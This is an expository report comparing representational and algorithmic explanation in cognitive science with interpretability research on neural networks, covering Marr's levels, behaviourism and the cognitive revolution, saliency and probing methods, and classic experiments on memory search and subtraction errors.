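# Representational and Algorithmic Explanation in Cognitive Science and Machine Learning

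## What is it to explain a system by its representations and algorithms?

Cognitive science studies minds as systems that process information. To explain a piece of intelligent behaviour, such as recognising a face or adding two numbers, a cognitive scientist describes what the person internally represents and what steps the person performs on those representations. Psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists have worked this way since the middle of the twentieth century. Since about 2020, a growing number of computer scientists have tried to explain artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognisers, in the same terms. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Mechanistic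 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives representations and computations equal importance, defining the aim as a succinct explanation of behaviour that refers to both.

The same evidence can fit more than one account of what a system represents and what it does with those representations, because a different assumption about the representations can make up for a different assumption about the steps. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s, and neural network researchers have run into it again, even though they can read every number inside the systems they study.

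### One sum, three descriptions

Suppose a person looks at 37 + 25 and writes 62. We can describe this as computing a function, a rule that pairs each input with one output. Addition is the function that takes (37, 25) to 62 and (3, 4) to 7. We can use this description to check the person's answers, but it leaves out how the person reached them.

A fuller description gives the representation and the steps. The person represents the numbers as strings of decimal digits, with the units on the right. They add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2, carry 1, then add 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6. One could also describe the parts that perform the steps, which are neurons, a hand and a pencil here, and would be transistors in a pocket calculator.

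David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued that we need all three descriptions to fully understand any information-processing machine. His example was a supermarket cash register. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) names the levels as follows.

The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register computes addition, whose properties hold however anyone writes the numbers. The reason it adds, and does not multiply, lies in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should leave the shopper where they began. Marr held that these conditions define addition. (Strictly they also fit some odder operations, such as taking the cube root of the sum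 of the cubes, so he needs a further premise, for instance that a penny more on a price puts a penny more on the bill.)

The algorithmic level specifies how a machine represents its input and output, and the algorithm it uses to get from one to the other. Most cash registers, for example, represent numbers as Arabic numerals and add them digit by digit, carrying as needed.

The implementation level covers the physical device. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in the cash register, even though their parts are quite different. It is harder than it looks to say exactly when a physical system carries out an algorithm. Marr's more extreme example was a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It runs the same standard unbeatable algorithm many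 people have programmed on ordinary computers.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. The computation and the hardware each narrow the choice of algorithm without determining it. He also thought that some facts need to be explained at a particular level. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical machinery. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A network of neurons with two stable states presumably causes the flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that never mentioned the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing.

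### Representations, and the steps they make easy

Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with rules for applying it. The Arabic, Roman and binary numeral systems are all representations of number in this sense, with thirty-seven written as 37, XXXVII and 100101 respectively. Each system makes some facts about a number easy to see and others hard. In Arabic numerals, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten (100, 1000), but not whether it is a power of two. In binary, powers of two are easy to recognize (sixty-four is 1000000), but powers of ten are not (one hundred is 1100100).

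The information that a representation makes explicit affects which steps are easy. To add XXXVII and XXV in Roman numerals, one can pool the symbols, which gives five Xs, two Vs and two Is, then trade the five Xs for an L and the two Vs for an X. This gives LXII, or 62, without requiring anyone to know what 7 plus 5 is. Column addition of Arabic numerals requires a memorised table of digit sums and a rule for carrying.

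Marr himself was much harder on Roman numerals. He thought it "not at all easy" to add, subtract or multiply with them, multiplication being the worst, and saw this as a key reason Roman mathematics lagged. That view is common but contested. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) modelled algorithms for adding and multiplying with Roman and Arabic numerals, counted the elementary steps, and found the two systems computationally similar, with trade-offs between the notation and the algorithm. A notation is hard or easy only relative to some procedure for using it. Roman numerals are hopeless for the multiplication method taught in school because that method and that notation don't suit each other.

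Even with the notation fixed, one function has many algorithms. Here are three for adding two numbers below one hundred in Arabic numerals:

- Column addition, as above. It needs a table of 100 digit sums and a place to keep the carry.
- Counting on. Start at 37 and count up 25 times. This needs no table at all, and the time it takes grows with the second number.
- Table look-up. Store all 10,000 pairs with their answers and find the right entry. This takes one step, and it is useless for 100 + 1.

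All three give 62, but they differ in speed, in memory and in how they go wrong. A person who forgets to carry will answer 52, which would be an odd error for someone who adds by counting on. Marr remarked that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits, and he had applied this point to his own work. Experiments on perception convinced him and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes was not the brain's, so they replaced it and kept the computational theory.

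Researchers today mostly use "representation" to mean an internal state, whereas Marr meant the whole scheme that the state belongs to. In the current sense, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. The digit held in a cash register's carry position is a representation, but the wear on its keys is not, because no operation of the register uses the information the wear carries about past prices. A process is an operation that changes one representation into another or into behaviour, such as adding two digits or printing a total. An algorithm is an ordered set of such processes that computes a function.

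Rival accounts of a system's representations and algorithms can fit the same input-output behavior. Marr mentions a choice that computer engineers face. People type in decimal numbers and want decimal numbers back, but electronic circuits are better suited to binary. The engineer can convert the numbers to binary, do the arithmetic and convert the result back, as general-purpose computers mostly do, or can build circuits that operate on decimals directly, as in most pocket calculators. Suppose one machine of each kind shows the same digits for the same key presses. The two machines use different representations and different algorithms for addition, but a user can't tell which is which from any list of sums. Response times might help, unless a designer had slowed the faster machine to match.

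You can find out how a calculator works by opening it and consulting its circuit diagram. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect its internals too, but it has no diagram that explains how they work.

### What a neural network consists of

An artificial neural network is a very long arithmetic formula whose constants a training program has set. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a constant, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function $f$, for example one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone:

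$$a = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b)$$

The constants $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weights, and the constant $b$ shifts the total. The result $a$ is the unit's activation for this input. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Computing the layers in order, from input to output, is called the forward pass.

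The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

Today's large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are nearly all transformers, a design from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give a plain account of how one works. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Every block has two parts:

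- An attention layer, which contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier token, then adds information from those tokens to this token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.
- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward layer), a small network of the plain kind described above. It works on each token's vector separately and adds its result to it.

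At the end, the model turns the last vector into a probability for each token that could come next. In the main phase of training, the desired output is the token that did come next in some real text. After "37 + 25 =", a well-trained model should put most of the probability on 62.

### Every weight in view, and no explanation yet

Much about such a model is already understood. Keller and Eisenmann note that the hardware rests on logic gates that follow simple rules, the software defines the route from input to output as a series of matrix multiplications, and the designers wrote the training objective themselves. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) adds that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, that students understand those lines, and that anyone can inspect every weight and activation after training.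 Yet the trained network is far harder to understand than the code that produced it, and the paper concludes that, for the time being, people understand networks best through their learning rules. Seven years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same situation, in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use Marr's levels to identify what is missing when we have a trained network but no interpretation of it. We can then give only a trivial description at the algorithmic level, in which the representations are the vectors and the algorithm is the forward pass.

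Both statements are true. Applied to "37 + 25 =", they describe a process that starts with long lists of numbers, performs an enormous number of multiplications and correctly ends at 62. But an account of a network that translates French would have the same form. The account doesn't show whether this network represents the two digits of 37 separately, whether anything in it functions as a carry, or, without testing it, whether it could add numbers longer than any in its training data. Marr made a similar point about a gas in a bottle. Nobody describes its temperature and pressure by writing one equation for each particle, even though the gas consists only of particles.

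The algorithm that trains a network is easy to confuse with the algorithm that the trained network runs. We can know how a child learned to add without knowing whether the child now carries or counts on. Davies and Khakzar discuss a proposal by Hamrick and Mohamed, who applied Marr's levels to a game-playing network. The computational level was the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level was the learning algorithm, and the implementation level was the choice of architecture and software. This analysis may help someone who is designing such a network, but it does not explain what the trained network represents or what steps it goes through to pick a move.

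One test of an explanation at the algorithmic level is whether someone could use it to build the system. Marr applied this test to neuroscience, complaining that physiologists' discovery of cells in the visual system that respond to the sight of a hand had not enabled anyone to program a hand-detector. Lillicrap and Kording similarly want an intermediate language in which people could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. By this test, a neural network's weights alone explain very little, because people can easily copy them but mostly can't write a network from an understanding of how it works.

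### Semantic and algorithmic interpretation

Davies and Khakzar divide the work of supplying the missing level into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation is finding out which properties of the input or the world a network's internal states represent, and whether the network uses them. Algorithmic interpretation is finding out what operations the network performs on its representations and what algorithm those operations make up. They drew the distinction because the usual description of mechanistic interpretability, as reverse-engineering a compiled program, clearly covers the operations but is vaguer about the representations.

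For a network that adds numbers, the semantic questions include whether some pattern of activation stands for the units digit of the first number, a pending carry, or only the rough size of the total. The algorithmic questions are about which parts combine the digits, in what order, and whether anything is carried. Answering one kind of question usually depends on answering the other. The claim that an attention head moves the carry to the next digit describes an operation, but it presupposes that the network represents a carry. Similarly, a researcher who finds information about a carry in the activations has not yet shown that any operation uses it.

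Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels this work belongs to. Davies and Khakzar place it at the level of representation and algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places most methods for looking inside a network at the level of implementation, along with recordings from neurons.

The methods have close counterparts in older sciences. A neuroscientist can test whether a brain region carries information about, say, the direction of a moving dot by training a model to predict the direction from the recorded activity. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probing in artificial networks as the same method. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that learns a mapping between a system's activations and a set of features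 that the researcher has defined independently of the system.

| In psychology and neuroscience | In network research | What the researcher does | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural decoding | Probing | Trains a small model to read a property of the input from internal activity | Representations |
| Lesion studies | Ablation | Compares behaviour when a part is intact with behaviour when it is damaged or switched off | Operations |
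| Cognitive models | Hypothesised algorithms | Writes down representations and steps, then checks the system against them | Both together |

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* quotes Kriegeskorte and Douglas's remark that decoding alone reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. Lesions and ablations reveal more about the process because they can show that a behaviour depends on a part, but what the part contributes is still a matter of interpretation. Someone who writes a cognitive model, or a hypothesised algorithm for a network, has to specify both the representations and the steps. A good fit is then evidence for the combination, and a different combination may fit just as well.

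## Did the study of neural networks repeat psychology's turn away from behaviourism?

In the early 1950s, many American psychologists explained behaviour by stimuli and responses and avoided talk of mental representations. By the end of the 1960s, representations were central to the field, a change known as the cognitive revolution. Davies and Khakzar think that research on neural networks may be going through a similar revolution, with mechanistic interpretability as the counterpart of cognitive psychology. Their comparison is more convincing as an argument about evidence than as a history.

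### What behaviourists claimed, and what told against them

Behaviourism began as a rule about what evidence psychologists should use. John B. Watson argued in 1913 that they should stop relying on people's reports of their own experience and aim to predict and control behaviour. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of a later generation, studied animals in a box with a bar on one wall. When a hungry rat presses the bar, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat comes to press more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. If pellets come only while a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then. The experimenter can describe all of this in terms of lights, presses and pellets.

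Other behaviourists, such as Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, were less strict and allowed "intervening variables" between stimulus and response, such as a level of hunger calculated from the hours since the last meal. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, describes these variables as tools for calculation that did not commit anyone to the existence of mental states.

Tolman's own rats made trouble for the idea that an animal learns only a chain of responses. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow several turns to a box of food. They then blocked the alley and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. A rat that had learned only a sequence of movements should have picked a path close to the blocked alley. Instead, 36 per cent of the rats took the path that ended a few inches from where the entrance to the food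 box had been, when random choice would have sent about 6 per cent there. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman concluded that something like a map of the surroundings had formed in the rat's brain. (There was a lamp near the food, so the rats may simply have run towards the light.)

Textbooks usually present that article as Tolman's break with behaviourism. Delmore argues that it was part of a continuing dispute among behaviourists about how far psychology should rely on physiology. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career, and he went on calling his models aids to thinking. The modern idea of a map stored in the brain dates from the 1970s. Delmore's is a minority reading, and it concerns what Tolman meant. Whatever he meant, the experiments were a problem for his stimulus-response rivals. Two of his contemporaries admitted this in 1954,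 though they complained that he had no clear theory of his own.

The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley gave a different argument against the theory that behaviour is a chain of responses, in which the sensation produced by each movement triggers the next one. In a 1951 paper, he pointed out that a musician's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second, which leaves too little time for each stroke to be felt before the next begins. Slips in speech and typing are also evidence against the theory. People often produce a sound or letter too early, which suggests that later parts of a sequence are already active before their turn. Lashley concluded that some plan of the whole sequence exists before the movements start.

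Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) applied terms from laboratory experiments on rats to language. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) argued that these terms lose their explanatory value when they are broadened enough to cover speech. "Stimulus" has a clear meaning in the laboratory, where the experimenter can switch on a light and count how often the rat presses a bar, but in that sense it covers almost nothing that people say. Skinner used the word more broadly. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner's explanation is that subtle properties of the painting control the response. If the person had said "Tilted", Skinner would have had to name some other property. An observer can then identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, and can't use it to predict anything. Similarly, once "reinforcement" includes rewards that a person only imagines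 or hopes for, it becomes another word for what the person wants.

Chomsky's positive argument started from the fact that newspaper readers understand new sentences that don't resemble earlier ones in any simple physical way, and notice misprints in them. He argued that readers can do this because they have internalised a grammar, which generates the sentences of the language. Citing Lashley, he added that we can only infer this grammar from what people do.

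Chomsky objected to Skinner's claim that the speaker contributes only trivially to the function connecting inputs and outputs, and that a few external factors are enough for precise prediction. He did not object to studying inputs and outputs. He wrote that without independent evidence from neurophysiology, nobody has any other data.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed what an account of the inner steps could look like. With Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist (1956), a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic and found them for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with its goal and chose an operation that would reduce the difference. If the operation did not yet apply, making it apply became a subgoal. Newell and Simon compared these steps with what students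 said aloud while working on the same problems. A running program shows that a theory of inner processes can be precise enough to test, though it does not prove that people go through the same steps. As Keller and Eisenmann note, these early cognitive scientists also considered neuroscience premature, because nobody knew which algorithms the neurons were carrying out.

The cognitive revolution changed psychologists' theories much more than what they measured. They continued to record choices, errors and response times.

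### The thesis about neural networks

Davies and Khakzar compare two families of methods to behaviourism. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it matters to the output, and a saliency map shows these scores for an image. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank's model that refused a loan might have granted it if the applicant had earned 3,000 more a year. Both explain a particular output by facts about the input, without mentioning what the network represents. Before large language models and similar systems, "explaining" a network usually meant feature attribution.

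They also think that most research on deep learning still rests on the behaviourist assumption that studying a model's behaviour is enough to understand its abilities, limits and risks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reject this assumption, and to that extent their work resembles the cognitive revolution in psychology. They describe the revolution in deep learning only as "potential".

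Their explanation of the shift points to a difference from psychology. They say researchers changed their questions when the networks changed. For a classifier trained on labelled pictures, the natural question is why it gave a particular picture its label. A model trained on a huge body of unlabelled text can do many tasks, so it is more natural to ask what it has learned. Psychologists, by contrast, were studying the same kind of system in 1965 as in 1945. They changed their minds about people because of experiments, arguments and the example of the computer.

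### How behavioural is a saliency map?

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog", before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let $S_c$ be the score for class $c$ and $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$. The saliency of the pixel is the size of the partial derivative

$$s_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

This derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. The map shows the size of $s_i$ at each pixel's position, so it is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced these maps, using a single backward pass through the network to compute all the derivatives. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error depends on each weight.

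A map of derivatives can mislead because it shows only the effects of small changes. Suppose that a "tiger" score grows with the amount $x$ of striped fur in the picture until it reaches a ceiling, so that $S = \min(1, x)$. In a picture where $x = 2$, the derivative is zero and the stripes are dark on the map, yet covering them up would lower the score from 1 to 0. Zeiler and Fergus placed a grey patch over parts of an image and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) presents a method based on a similar idea.

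The grey patch is a purely behavioural method, since it needs only inputs and outputs. The gradient also depends only on the function from images to scores, although the backward pass uses the network's weights to compute it quickly. Someone without access to the weights could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and rerunning the network, which would take about 150,000 runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same gradient maps, however different they are inside. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues named this property "implementation invariance" in 2017 and argued that every attribution method should have it. So the comparison with behaviourism is fair for the plain gradient map.

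It is less fair to Grad-CAM, a widely used successor that works on an inner layer. In an image network, each detector in such a layer produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with one activation for each region of the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the method. Take the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$, average it over the $Z$ positions in the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then add up the maps with these weights and keep the positive part:

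$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap $L$ depends on the network's intermediate computations, so two networks with identical behaviour can have different heatmaps.

A map computed from a network's internals may not reveal anything about what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive signals through on the backward pass, produced much the same outline of the object even when none of the trained weights remained.

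Chomsky's point about the painting applies to all of these maps. A heatmap may show which areas of a canvas raise the score for "Dutch", but not whether the colours, the brushwork or a windmill made the difference. The researcher looks at the bright patch and decides afterwards which property mattered. The maps resemble Skinner's explanations only in this respect, however. Skinner believed that the speaker contributes very little, and a researcher can draw a saliency map without believing this of a network.

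### Hidden units in 1986

The dates of neural network research don't fit the usual story about psychology, in which behaviourism comes first and representations follow. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, arrange the research in a similar order, from saliency maps to probes, then attention patterns, then circuits. That order is useful for teaching, but Davies and Khakzar themselves say that the two kinds of research emerged concurrently. The 2013 paper on saliency maps contains both. Its other technique generates an image that maximises the score for a class, to visualise the network's notion of that class, and the paper credits earlier researchers who had done the same for single neurons.

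Researchers were examining the internal workings of neural networks long before saliency maps existed. In the 1980s, the psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists built small networks as models of thought and wanted to know what the hidden units, those between input and output, had come to represent.

Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 is a good example. Hinton invented two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Twelve relations, such as "has father" and "has aunt", gave 104 facts about them. The network received a person and a relation and had to output the relative or relatives. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", it should produce Jennifer and Margaret. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English or as a member of the youngest generation.

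The input units for people fed into a layer of only six hidden units. Because just one person's unit was on at a time, its weight to a hidden unit determined how strongly that hidden unit responded to the person. After training the network on 100 of the facts, Hinton could read each hidden unit's response to all 24 people from its weights. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another varied with generation, and a third with the branch of the family.

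These properties help answer such questions. The answer always has the same nationality as the person asked about, and "has father" always leads one generation up. The network also gave correct answers for the four facts Hinton had held back, which suggests that it was using these properties and had not just memorised the list. A researcher today would probably also switch off the generation unit to see which answers went wrong, but Hinton did not. In this report's terms, this was semantic interpretation with an incomplete test of use.

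Others soon looked at patterns across many hidden units. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did this for NETtalk (1987), a network that learned to pronounce English text. They took the average pattern of hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, grouped similar patterns, and found that vowels had separated from consonants. Jeffrey Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in simple sentences and grouped its activations in the same way. Nouns and verbs fell into separate clusters, and the nouns divided further into living and non-living things. Today's language models are trained on a task close to Elman's.

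Connectionists disagreed with followers of Newell and Simon about whether the mind works by rules and symbols, but both camps explained behaviour by internal representations. The study of neural networks therefore had its cognitive period first. Saliency maps were most popular about thirty years later, when networks that classified photographs had become commercially useful and their users wanted reasons for particular outputs.

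### The word "mechanistic"

The field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", makes the turn look sharper than it was. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles on circuits in image networks. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which dominated the interpretation of image networks and had begun to attract doubts. Within computer vision, the programme was new and did differ from saliency methods.

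Researchers who studied language had a different history and borrowed saliency methods only occasionally. From about 2016 they trained probes, analysed attention patterns and looked for neurons that responded to sentiment or syntax, and some altered activations to test their findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when Olah's group and others turned to language models in 2021, they were continuing an existing field, often without knowing its literature. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, remarked on social media in 2023 that researchers kept reinventing probing.

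Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of "mechanistic" in circulation:

- research that explains a network's output by causal mechanisms inside it;
- any research on a network's internals;
- work by the community that grew up around Olah's articles, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about catastrophic risks from AI;
- all interpretability research.

Under the last two uses, whether work counts as mechanistic depends more on who did it than on how they did it, with odd results. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching (copying an activation from one run of a network into another) as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Olah coined the term to exclude gradient-based attribution, but mechanistic researchers have since returned to using that method.

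It is hard to measure a revolution by how often a label like "mechanistic interpretability" appears. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a large index of academic publications and found 23 items from 2024 that combined that term with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that the first figure misses work published on blogs and work that doesn't use the name.

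### Behaviour after the turn

Behavioural research on networks has also continued. The developers of many leading language models keep the weights private, so outsiders can learn about these models mainly by sending them text and studying the replies. Keller and Eisenmann review a series of such studies on whether models can track what people believe. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, passed the original version but often predicted that the person would believe the label even when the popcorn was visible.

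Ullman used a behavioural method, examining only inputs and outputs, but this experiment was not behaviourist because it tested a hypothesis about whether the model represents beliefs. Cognitive psychologists have always worked this way. A history that pairs behavioural methods with behaviourism, and internal methods with cognitive science, does not fit their work well.

Davies and Khakzar would accept much of this. They describe behavioural and mechanistic explanation as complementary, and note that a hospital still needs to know why a network produced a particular output. They also mention methods that mix the two, such as class activation mapping, which uses activations inside the network to find the parts of the input that mattered to the output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and call the contrast misleading.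 Patterns of error can suggest which algorithm to look for. A researcher who alters a component learns what it does by watching how the output changes, so even the most internal methods depend on behaviour.

These concessions leave little of the historical parallel. Network researchers had no long behaviourist orthodoxy to overthrow, and they did not discover representations after saliency maps had failed. But the argument that drove the cognitive revolution also applies to networks. If someone covered or varied each digit in "37 + 25 =" and recorded the effect on a network's answer, all four digits would turn out to matter. The same is true of every system that adds correctly, whether it carries, counts on or looks the answer up in a table, because changing any digit changes the sum. A complete and accurate account of which inputs matter can therefore still leave unknown which representations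 and steps the system uses.

Interpretability researchers can look inside a network to see whether it carries when it adds. Newell, Simon and the psychologists who followed them could not inspect a person's thinking directly, so they had to design tasks in which people who carry would behave differently from people who count.

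## What can behaviour alone show about the processes behind it?

A child who adds 5 and 3 by counting on from the larger number ("6, 7, 8") counts three times, so sums should take longer as the smaller number grows. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-graders on simple sums and found that answers took about 0.4 seconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number. Adults showed the same pattern, but each unit added only about 0.02 seconds. Nobody can count silently at fifty numbers a second, so Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer and fall back on counting, at the child's speed, about one time in twenty, which would give the same average increase (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02).

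The adults' average times are therefore consistent with two different accounts, one in which adults count very fast and another in which they usually recall the answer from memory but occasionally count slowly. To reject the first account, Groen and Parkman needed a separate fact about how quickly people can count.

### Timing a search through memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, used response times to study how people check whether something is on a list they have just memorised. His subjects saw between one and six different digits, one after another. A warning signal and a test digit followed two seconds later. Subjects pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They made very few mistakes, so the useful measure was how long they took to respond.

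The average time rose in a nearly perfect straight line. With $s$ digits in memory, it was about

$$397 + 38s \ \text{milliseconds}$$

or 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds go on seeing the digit, pulling the lever and anything else that doesn't depend on the length of the list. In a second experiment, people kept the same set of digits in mind for well over a hundred trials, and the slope was again 38 milliseconds.

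Sternberg also concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it runs to the end of the list even after a match. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would make on average $(s+1)/2$ comparisons before a "yes" and $s$ before a "no". With six digits, that is 3.5 against 6. The line for "yes" should then be half as steep as the line for "no", but the two were about equally steep. Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search can be quicker than one that stops at a match if checking for a match is slow and can't happen during the scan, because people then need to check only once, at the end.

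A search that is serial, or one item at a time, is not the only kind that slows down with longer lists. Suppose that all the comparisons start together, in parallel, and the person answers when the last one finishes. The slowest of six comparisons will usually take longer than the slowest of two, just as a group of six friends usually waits longer for its last member. Sternberg knew this and had an answer. If the comparison times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the average wait for the slowest is

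$$m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{s}\right)$$

The second item adds half of $m$ and the sixth adds only a sixth of $m$, so the line flattens as items are added. More generally, any parallel process with independent comparison times has an upper limit on how fast its average can rise, and the average in Sternberg's data rose faster than that.

The weak point is the word "independent". James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, showed from 1969 onwards that a parallel process can imitate a serial one exactly if the comparisons share a limited supply of effort. Let a serial process finish comparisons at a rate $v$, so that each takes $1/v$ on average (38 milliseconds here), again with an exponential distribution. In the parallel rival, the $k$ comparisons still unfinished share the same total rate equally, and each proceeds at $v/k$. The rate at which the next one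 finishes is then

$$k \times \frac{v}{k} = v$$

which is the rate of the serial process. This holds at every stage, so the two processes have the same average time, $s/v$, and the same spread of times around it. Collecting more response times of this kind will never separate them.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, thought that psychologists had revived the serial–parallel question because of the then-fashionable "bottleneck" view, which holds that people can handle only so much information at once. The steep line in Sternberg's data is good evidence for some such limit, whether or not people process items one at a time. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, complain that researchers have often confused it with other questions, including how much capacity a system has and when it stops processing.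 They call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart", but they also review experiments that distinguish them.

One successful design slows each comparison separately. Suppose a person has to check two digits on a screen, each check takes 100 milliseconds, and smudging a digit adds 50. A serial process takes 200 milliseconds with clean digits, 250 with one smudged and 300 with both. A parallel process that waits for the slower check takes 100, 150 and 150, because the two delays overlap. The design also relies on the assumption that smudging one digit does not slow the check of the other, which may fail if the two checks share effort.

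Psychologists still disagree about how people do Sternberg's task. Some think people mainly judge how familiar the test digit feels, without scanning, but Sternberg was still defending the exhaustive scan fifty years later.

### Wrong answers in subtraction

Errors can be more informative than response times, because a wrong procedure often leads to a particular wrong answer. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, built a system for working out why a pupil gets sums wrong. They described a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller procedures, any of which could have a faulty version, or "bug". Their program BUGGY could run a faulty procedure on a pupil's worksheet and check whether it produced the pupil's wrong answers.

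Consider a child who writes 253 − 118 = 145. The correct answer is 135. The child may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top: 8 − 3 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1. Or the child may know how to borrow but forget to reduce the next column: 13 − 8 = 5, then 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1. A second problem separates the two:

| Procedure | 253 − 118 | 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
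| Correct subtraction | 135 | 14 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 145 | 26 |
| Borrow, but don't reduce the next column | 145 | 24 |

The first problem cannot distinguish the two bugs because they happen to give the same answer. When the lower digit exceeds the upper one by $d$, the first bug produces $d$ in that column and the second produces $10 - d$. These are equal only if $d = 5$, as with 8 and 3. A teacher who knew about both bugs would avoid such pairs, but one who had thought of only one bug would take the child's answer as confirming it.

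The two bugs differ in both what the child represents and the steps the child follows. A child with the first bug treats a column as an unordered pair of digits, while a child with the second keeps track of which digit is on top but leaves out a step.

Brown's group used BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, on the work of thousands of pupils and assembled a long catalogue of subtraction bugs. Brown and Kurt VanLehn later called this catalogue an ad hoc theory "by design", because they had written it in the most powerful language they could find. New bugs were easy to describe in that language, so the catalogue could hardly be wrong about which bugs exist. They therefore tried to predict the bugs. On their account, a child who reaches a step they can't do, such as 3 − 8, improvises a small repair and carries on. Taking 3 from 8 is one such repair, and writing 0 is another.

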